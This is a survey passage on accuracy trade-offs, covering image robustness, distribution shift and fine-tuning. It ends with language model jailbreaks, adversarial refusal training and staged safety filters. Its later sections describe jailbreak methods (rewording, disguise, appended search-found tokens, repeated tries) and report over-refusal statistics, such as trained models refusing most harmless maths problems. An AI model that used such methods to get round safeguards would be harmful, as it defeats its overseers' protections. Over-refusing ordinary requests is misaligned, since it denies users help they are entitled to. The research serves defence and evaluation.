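The three surveys are compatible because they compare different things. Bunzel compared models trained for robustness with ordinary ones, whereas the other two surveys compared ordinary models with each other. Su and colleagues tailored tiny changes to each network, while Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes not designed against any particular model and did not test gradient-based attacks. A large ordinary model may cope well with patterns and blur and still fail against tailored changes. Both undefended networks that Croce and colleagues list have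 zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

A network can be robust to tailored changes but not to visible ones, such as fog. Croce and colleagues added dense fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10.

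## Accuracy when the data change naturally

Data can change without an attacker, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a ranger moves a wildlife camera to another valley. Under changes like these, models with higher in-distribution accuracy have usually had higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, which is the opposite of a trade-off. The pattern has exceptions, some of which appear only when researchers examine a subset of the new data.

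### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They trained each model on one data source, then measured its accuracy on fresh data from that source (in-distribution) and on data from another (out-of-distribution). When they plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, with one point per model, the points lay close to a rising line for most pairs of sources. The table gives R², which would be 1 if every point lay exactly on the line.

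| Training source | New source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set of the same kind | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
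| Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |

The last row covers networks pretrained on ImageNet. For networks trained only on the wildlife photographs, R² was 0.536. On CIFAR-10 and its newly collected test set, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training images only moved it along the line.

Both axes of the chart are stretched. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy with

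z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3. The step from 97.7% to 99.87% therefore takes up as much room as the step from 50% to 84.1%. Without the stretching, the points still rise together but follow a straight line less closely.

A rising line is compatible with a large drop in accuracy. Suppose every model's z is lower by 1 on the new data:

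| In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 points |
| 99.87% | 97.7% | 2.1 points |

All three invented models do worse on the new data, but their ranking stays the same, so the best model for the new source is the one that does best on the old source. There would be a trade-off only if the ranking changed.

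Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the line. They consider two bell-shaped classes with d features and noise of standard deviation σ. The new source multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also shifts the class centres by a distance β in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on this direction,

z on the new source ≈ (α/γ) × z on the old source.

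With probability 1 − δ, the error in this approximation is at most

(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

For 100,000 features, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and a probability of 95%, that is about 0.004. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction that affects the classifier's score, so the shift hardly matters.

The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data can disappear if someone who knows the classifier chooses how the data change. So finding that the two accuracies rise together under natural changes is not evidence against a trade-off under attack.

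### Changes that break the pattern

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend. When they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise whose variation across pixels resembled that of the photographs, as their theory would predict. The trend was also weaker in a version of the wildlife dataset that split the training and test images differently. The results for tumour slides from WILDS did not follow a precise line. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

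When a chart of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy is scattered, the first is a poor guide to the second, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for a conflict in the tumour slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks of the same design with different random starting weights and retrained only the last layer of each. Varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data gave them 1,000 classifiers in total. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

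To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, with the loss

classification loss + 10 × similarity,

where "similarity" measures how far the 24 classifiers rely on the same features. The penalty forces some of them to use features that ordinary training would neglect. In the resulting charts, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

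Earlier surveys could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the points formed a vertical strip with no visible trend. A survey also misses the pattern if it keeps only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy, because it discards models that are less accurate in-distribution but more accurate on other data.

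Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets and found a conflict of some degree in four:

- In abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, and in the bird images with mismatched backgrounds, the conflict was clear.
- In online comments, it was pronounced when they retrained the whole network, but minimal when they trained only the last layer.
- In yearbook portraits from different decades, it was small and appeared only among the most accurate models.
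- In hospital records, the two accuracies mostly rose together.

They add that the best published methods for the tumour slides, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat all of their classifiers on both measures. The conflict they found there is therefore at least partly a method trade-off.

### What a spurious correlation costs

Teney and colleagues attribute such conflicts to spurious correlations. They prove that adding a spurious feature to a linear model lowers the error on the training source, but raises it on the new source if the feature's behaviour changes enough.

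Part of this loss of accuracy can be inherent. Suppose the bird is easy to recognise in 90% of photographs, and only the background gives a clue in the other 10%. The background matches the bird in 95% of photographs from the training source but in 20% of those from the new source, whether or not the bird is easy to recognise.

| Rule | Training source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bird if it is clear, otherwise the background | 99.5% | 92% |
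| Use the bird if it is clear, otherwise guess | 95% | 95% |
| Always use the background | 95% | 20% |

Choosing between the top two rules involves a trade-off. No single rule is best for both sources, because an unclear photograph has different label probabilities in each. But a network that relies on the background even when the bird is clear, as in the bottom row, does worse than the top rule on both sources, and by 72 points on the new one. Only a small part of a large drop in accuracy may therefore come from using the background well.

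Teney and colleagues point out that collecting more data from the same source does not remove a spurious correlation. If most water birds in the source appear on water, most will in a larger sample too. However, the larger sample will also contain more pictures of water birds on land, which may help a network learn to recognise the bird itself.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can turn a positive correlation between accuracy on the training source and accuracy on a new source into a negative one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using networks that judged whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five. The researchers gave some training images the wrong label, made each digit's colour partly predict its label, and trained the networks until they fitted every training label. The new source had no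 wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on the training source also did better on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks for satellite images, where the geographic region was the misleading clue:

| Training labels | Does the network fit all of them? | Relation between the two accuracies |
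|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Many wrong | Yes | Negative |
| Many wrong | No | Positive, but weaker |

In these experiments, the misleading clue reversed the relation only when the networks also memorised wrong labels. The satellite experiment used an extreme noise rate of 50%, so its results do not show how often ordinary labelling errors have this effect.

Memorising can be harmful because the features that really indicate the label cannot explain a wrong one. The network has to fit it with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Sanyal and colleagues analysed a linear classifier that uses k of these features. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that a change of source turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

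1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here, the weights of the nuisance features lie between τ and M in size. The new source shifts these features against the classifier by an average distance γ, with standard deviation σ. C is the highest score the classifier gives a correct answer before the change. The bound applies when the average total reduction in the score, kτγ, is at least C.

For example, let every nuisance weight be 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1. Each nuisance feature then lowers the score by 0.05 on average. With 20 such features, the average total drop just cancels a score of 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With 40, at least 71% of the correct answers become wrong, and with 100, more than 99.9% do. On the training source, by contrast, no common shift pushes all the nuisance features in the harmful direction.

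More training data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy when some labels are wrong. A larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them, and a network that fits them all relies on more nuisance features. In a simulation with a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. This is a method trade-off, since stopping training early or correcting the labels can avoid it.

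### Reversals hidden in an average

Accuracy on new data can be positively related to in-distribution accuracy overall but negatively related to it on part of the new data. Suppose a better model raises in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 90%. On 70% of the new data, accuracy falls from 62% to 58%, but on the other 30% it rises from 30% to 80%. Accuracy on the new data as a whole still rises, from 52.4% to 64.6%.

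Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. They first train many models on one source and record which examples from the new source each model gets right. For a chosen subset size S, a program then looks for the S examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy. Checking every possible subset would take far too long. The program instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

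correlation + λ (S − sum of weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets that term's importance. For each dataset, the table lists the largest subset with a reported correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| New source | Models | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
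| Tumour slides, one hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the most striking case, models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth collection from a single institution. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.86 across all the images in the fifth collection, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for the same number of images, −0.83 for 50,000 and almost zero for 60,000, so the exact size of the reversed subset is uncertain. A type of abnormality in the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the whole collection.

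Because the program searches thousands of images for a negative correlation, it could find one by exploiting chance differences between models. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with 60% of the models, adjusting the search with another 20% and measuring the correlation on the remaining 20%. The negative correlation on the X-rays also persisted when the models used for selection had different network designs from those used for measurement, though its strength changed. Random subsets generally kept a positive correlation, and selecting images by how much they differed from the training images also failed to find the negative correlations.

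These checks are good evidence that the search did not find the reversals by chance, but they do not establish that spurious correlations cause them, because wrong labels in the new source could also cause reversals. If an X-ray with a visible abnormality is labeled "no finding", a better model is more likely to detect the abnormality and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that difficulty or random label errors cannot explain the result, because the most frequently misclassified images usually had a correlation near zero. But an image that nearly every model gets wrong cannot produce a correlation in either direction. Running the same search on images from the training source would be a more informative test, because wrong labels could cause a reversal there too, whereas a clue that still works in that source should not.

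Correlation also measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If accuracy on a subset fell steadily from 61% to 60% while in-distribution accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the correlation would be close to −1 despite the trivial loss.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on images and text but not specifically on these tasks. Their correlation on the selected examples was positive, between 0.62 and 1.00 in the five image datasets listed. This fits the idea that the conflict comes from clues learned in the training source. However, the researchers warn that the models may have seen these public datasets before.

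### Accuracy on the worst-served group

OODSelect picks out examples after the models have made their mistakes. Developers often know in advance which groups a model might serve badly, and can train it to protect them. This may lower its average accuracy, as with these two invented models:

| | Majority group (95% of cases) | Minority group (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
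| Model B | 94% | 90% | 93.8% |

Model B gives up 2.3 points of average accuracy to raise worst-group accuracy from 60% to 90%. If the minority's share of cases is p, B has the higher average when

30p > 4(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 12%. If both groups were equally common, B would average 92% and A only 79%. A developer who expects the minority to grow may therefore prefer B even on average accuracy.

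Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a network to minimise the loss of its worst group. Every training example needs a group label, but the network does not see these labels when it is in use. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, the program gives each group a weight. As training proceeds, it multiplies a group's weight by

e^(η × the group's loss),

rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and uses them to decide how much each group's loss influences the network. Take two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 0.1. After one update of both, their weights are 47.5% and 52.5%. A group whose loss stays high gains more and more influence.

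Group DRO did not work reliably on its own. A large network can fit every training example, so the training loss approaches zero for every group and no group has a high loss to prioritise. The errors appear only on new examples. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the networks classified by hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The network then fits some examples badly, and the training objective determines which ones. On the bird images, with a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training fitted the rare combinations poorly and reached 21.3% accuracy on its worst group, while group DRO reached 84.6%.

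They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. They did this to protect small groups more, because networks tend to do much worse on new examples from them. The added term is 0.13C for a group of 56 images and 0.017C for a group of 3,600. On the bird images, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

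Each cell in the next table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, after a wider search for good settings. "Equal weighting" means drawing training examples from each group equally often. In MultiNLI, the network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weighting | Group DRO |
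|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on backgrounds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. On CelebA, it had higher worst-group accuracy than equal weighting at the same average accuracy, so some of the accuracy loss from equal weighting was avoidable. On MultiNLI, equal weighting had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

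The remaining loss on the bird images is probably not all inherent. A bird's species does not depend on the background, so a classifier that always recognised the bird would be perfect in every group. Scarce data are a plausible cause, since only 56 training pictures show water birds on land. Another is how networks use the features they have learned. Deep feature reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps an ordinary network and retrains only its last layer on groups of equal size. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that this gave results similar to group DRO's. The ordinary network had therefore already learned useful features of the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

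Delzer and Bender reimplemented both methods and tested them under harsher conditions. Most of their tests used only 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, whereas CelebA's smallest group in the original study had 1,387. They also applied group DRO only after the networks had learned the misleading feature, not from the start of training, so their study does not directly repeat the original experiments. Methods that first analyse which features a network relies on generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent of these generates versions of images with only the misleading feature changed, has a person or a reliable model label them, and adds them to the training data.

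Scarce data also made it hard to choose between trained networks. The validation set, which developers use to make this choice, had only two images from each minority group. A network's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky guess could decide which network looked best. When groups are this small, developers may fail to find a good compromise between average and worst-group accuracy even if one exists.

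### Fine-tuning a broadly trained model

Developers now often take a network trained on a large, varied dataset and train it further on their own data. This step, called fine-tuning, makes the network more accurate on the developer's task but sometimes less accurate on other data.

Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on both the training source and the new source than networks trained from scratch. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, the pretrained networks lay on the same line as those trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles may help a network cope with new cameras, while satellite images are always taken from above.

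They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, restricting the answers to the ten classes. These networks' accuracies on the original and newly collected test sets were closer together than the usual linear trend predicts. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to cause part of the usual drop. A smaller drop remained, which suggests that the new images are also harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

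Andreassen and colleagues followed networks through fine-tuning. According to Teney and colleagues, these networks began with higher out-of-distribution accuracy than is usual for networks with the same in-distribution accuracy, but ended up without this advantage. A network can lose this advantage even while its accuracy improves both in and out of distribution. In the online comments that Teney and colleagues studied, however, both accuracies usually peaked and then declined. The peaks came at different points in training, so the best time to stop for one accuracy was not the best for the other.

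Kumar and colleagues (2022) proved that fine-tuning can create a conflict between the two accuracies even in a network with two linear layers. A tiny network of this kind shows how the damage can occur. Its output is

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Earlier training has already found the right inner weights, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the outer weight v is new and starts at 0. In all the fine-tuning data, x₂ is 0.

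Fine-tuning in very small steps changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. It never changes b₂, which has no effect on the output because x₂ is 0 in all the fine-tuning data. The network is then exactly right on that data, but on new inputs where x₂ is not 0, it multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. Training only v would have ended at v = 1 and given the right answer everywhere.

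In this example, the loss of accuracy on new inputs brings no benefit, so it comes entirely from the training method. Real networks rarely start with perfect inner weights, though, and high accuracy on the developer's task may require changing them. A compromise is to train the last layer first and then the whole network, so that the last layer fits the existing features before the inner weights begin to change.

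Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found that averaging a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning can improve accuracy on both sources. The averaged weights are

(1 − a) × old weights + a × new weights,

where a is between 0 and 1. A linear example with a = 0.5 shows how this can help. The correct output is again x₁ + x₂, and the two features are uncorrelated. The average square of x₁ is 1 in both sources, while that of x₂ is 0.1 in the training source and 1 in the new one.

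| Model | Weights for x₁, x₂ | Squared error, training source | Squared error, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.161 | 0.17 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.2, 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.29 |
| Average of the two | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.019 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error on the training source and increased it on the new one. Averaging the two models gives lower error on both sources than either model alone because the original model's weight for x₁ was too low and the fine-tuned model's was too high. If fine-tuning had given x₁ a weight of 0.95, the errors in the weights would not have cancelled, and averaging would have raised the error on the training source from 0.028 to 0.060 while still lowering it on the new source. The developer would have had to choose which source to favor.

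Averaging the weights of two deep networks differs from averaging their answers, and it usually produces a useless network if the two are unrelated. The method relies on the fine-tuned network having started from the old one, which keeps their weights compatible. The result is a single network that, unlike a mixture of two classifiers, takes no more computation to run than the original. Where it is more accurate than the fine-tuned network on both sources, the accuracy that fine-tuning lost on new data was not a necessary sacrifice for its accuracy on the developer's task.

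## Language models: resisting attack and answering ordinary requests

Language models, such as those behind chatbots, write text instead of choosing a label. Their developers want them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon, however someone phrases them, and to stay useful on harmless requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Attackers may reword the request, disguise its purpose, add text that a computer search has found to work, or try many times. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. Over-refusal is the model's refusal of harmless requests.

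A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. An image classifier can't get high robust accuracy by giving the same answer every time, because robust accuracy counts correct answers. One that labels every CIFAR-10 picture a cat scores only 10%. Attack success rate counts only harmful answers, so it means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests and a test of general ability, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

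### Moving a filter's threshold and improving the filter

Many developers add a filter, a separate program that scores how harmful each request seems and blocks those that score above a threshold. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block 100,000 out of ten million. Raising the threshold reduces that number but lets more harmful requests through.

In the following invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the curves are 3 apart for the ordinary filter and 5 apart for the better one.

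| Harmless requests blocked, out of ten million | Harmful requests missed, ordinary filter | Harmful requests missed, better filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (5%) | 9% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 (1%) | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 54% | 2.8% |

Moving down a column lowers one error and raises the other. Replacing the ordinary filter at 1% with the better one at 0.1% lowers both, so the trade-off within a column comes from the filter, not the requests.

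Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a filter with a small error rate can block mostly harmless ones. If the traffic contains 10 million harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones, the ordinary filter, set to wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, blocks 100,000 of them and about 7,500 harmful ones. About 93% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless.

Suppose an attacker rewords harmful requests to look more like harmless ones, which lowers their scores by 1. The ordinary filter, set to block 1% of harmless requests, then misses 63% of the harmful ones instead of 25%. To get back to 25%, the developer has to lower the threshold until the filter blocks about 920,000 harmless requests. Making a filter resist attack can therefore cause over-refusal even if the developer never intended to restrict more topics.

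### Training the model itself to resist

Developers can also train the model to refuse under attack, using a version of the adversarial training that researchers developed for images. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined two kinds of alteration. Their program first takes a reworded version of a harmful request. It then slightly shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model, in whichever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. Training lowers the average of

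log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(safe answer | attacked request) − log P(good answer | ordinary request),

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The last term is there to preserve the model's usefulness.

The researchers tested four models on 40 harmful requests with a range of attacks, and counted a request as a failure if at least one attack worked. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

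| Model | Harmful requests answered under at least one attack | MMLU score | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% → 15.0% | 56.2% → 55.8% | 98.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% → 25.0% | 60.8% → 59.1% | 98.0% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 15.0% | 77.7% → 75.6% | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 7.5% | 81.1% → 80.7% | 98.8% → 47.2% |

Making the models robust barely lowered their MMLU scores, but it made three of the four refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. These requests are harder than everyday ones, and Qwen2.5-32B still answered 90% of 40 simpler harmless questions. The attack figures are imprecise. The 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B is three requests out of 40, so the rate on a larger set of similar requests could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 20%.

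Qwen2.5-32B's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 85.4% to 70.3% after extra training. A version trained only on reworded requests scored 71.6%, and for every harmful request, at least one attack still worked against this version. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the extra training, whether or not it made the model robust.

Some of the over-refusal was avoidable too. An earlier method that only shifts embeddings left Zephyr-7B open to attack on 70.0% of harmful requests, and the model answered just 50.8% of XSTest. *MixAT* does better on both measures. Adding attacks found by computer search to the training lowered Llama3-8B's attack success rate further, from 25% to 15%, and raised its XSTest score from 40.0% to 47.6%. For this model, the trade-off was with computation rather than usefulness, since training took almost 13 hours instead of less than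 two on the same chip. But on Zephyr-7B, the same addition lowered the XSTest score from 74.0% to 56.4%.

The training leaves the original weights W₀ in place and adds a correction AB, so a developer can adjust its strength afterwards by using

W = W₀ + λAB.

On Zephyr-7B, increasing λ lowered the attack success rate but gradually reduced usefulness. Above λ = 1, the model refused many harmless requests. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness. The setting λ thus works much like the coefficient in TRADES.

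### Harmless cues learned with harmful ones

Over-refusal often resembles a spurious correlation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The request contains harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". If these phrases appear in safety training mainly alongside refusals, a model can learn to refuse requests that contain them.

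To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. Before training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in harmless examples with normal answers reduced the rate only to 71.4%, or to 45.4% for vaguer rewordings that had less in common with the originals.

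Their remedy was to use the cleaned-up requests as the harmless examples. The next table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones, under both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for suitable responses.

| Training | Conversation requests refused | Maths problems refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
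|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning, general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning, matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has learned the wrong rule rather than caution about danger. A small set of matched examples largely corrected this, but also made the model answer more harmful requests. Although Xue and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension, their experiments show a conflict only for particular models and training sets, and a better method might still reduce it.

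The harmful requests in the table did not include an attack. In a separate test, the researchers attacked Llama 2. Training with matched examples cut the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 62.4% to 5.8%, while refusals of ordinary conversation requests rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. All these figures rely on a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misjudge an evasive or useless answer.

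*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) supports the same explanation. It tracked a small model during safety training and found that the model began to refuse harmless requests early on. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly, including harmless ones.

The wording of refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a typical safety response into the refusal and the reason for it, and finds that formulaic openings make models more sensitive to superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals while preserving safety. Such a model should better distinguish a question about shooting someone from one about where to shoot a good photo. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) report that teaching models to reason before they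 answer also eases the trade-off, though it does not remove the underlying problem.

### Larger models learn robustness from fewer examples

Increasing a model's size alone does not reliably make it resist attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. In the main attack, a program searched for ten tokens (words or parts of words) that would change the model's answer when added to the end of the text.

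Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

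Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds, each time adding 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and training on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to become equally robust. They still needed more computation in total because each round required more.

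Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments. This may be because the attack added an odd string to the end of a text, which a classifier could learn to ignore without losing accuracy on ordinary texts. When the researchers moved the string to the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness. Larger models kept most of theirs when the string was near the end but not at it.

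At any given model size, attackers gained the advantage when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues. Robustness would then be easier to maintain. However, the study did not measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests, so it does not show how much usefulness their users would lose in exchange for this robustness.

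### How far results from images carry over

Most image research uses an agreed limit on how much an attack can change the image, but text has no equivalent. A request can keep its meaning even if every word changes, or have it reversed by adding "not". An attack success rate therefore depends on which attacks the testers try and how many times they try them. For example, Dékány and colleagues found that sampling Llama3-8B's answers more randomly hardly changed the average attack success rate, but made it more likely that at least one of ten tries would produce a harmful answer.

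Researchers can set a numerical limit on how far embeddings are shifted, but a model that resists every shift within that limit may still be vulnerable to reworded requests. After training only on small embedding shifts, Qwen2.5-32B refused all 40 plain harmful requests, but three rewording attacks succeeded on 27.5%, 40% and 65% of them. Most shifted embeddings do not correspond to any actual text, so an attacker could not send them, and the training misses many inputs that an attacker could send.

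The proofs about images require a precise set of allowed changes, and the measurements of distances between photographs require a matching definition of distance. Neither establishes how much over-refusal is unavoidable in a chatbot. The more general lessons still apply: protection against one attack may not extend to another, published results can overestimate robustness, and a better method can improve both sides of a trade-off.

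Disguising a request to a language model may also make the answer worse, a limit on attackers that pixel budgets do not impose. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two ways of disguising requests lowered a model's accuracy on a graduate-level science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attack can therefore get past a filter and still give the attacker little help. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers may find other disguises that lower accuracy less.

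### Filters in deployed systems

The most useful evidence on a safeguard's drawbacks compares the same model with and without it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published such figures for filters against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, its first filter of this kind reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that this filter increased computation by 23% and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic. Because a separate filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, it should not make the model worse at answering the requests that get through.

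The newer version works in stages. A probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the model's internal values, checks every conversation at almost no cost. When its score is high, a stronger classifier examines the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores. If the first check costs a and the second costs b, and a share s of the traffic needs both, the average cost is

a + s × b.

In an earlier two-stage design, a was about a third of b and s was 10%, so the compute required was about 0.43b. With a probe, a is close to zero and s is 5.5%, so the compute falls to about 0.055b, about one eighth as much.

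The table compares four versions. A high-risk attack is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Filter | Computation compared with older filter | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Checks answers together with requests | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
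| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version is better than the older filter in every column. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to total computation. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in ten million requests, and some of those requests may have been harmful. Users also do not have to wait for a check of the finished text, because these filters check an answer while the model is writing it.

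The size of the improvement is less certain. The older filter's refusal rate was 0.38% in the original report but 0.073% in the later comparison, so the drop to 0.05% may be large or modest. The evidence on attacks is also limited. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older filter in 695,000 attempts and one on the final version in 198,000. If the two filters were equally secure, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. The protected models and some of the test questions also differed.

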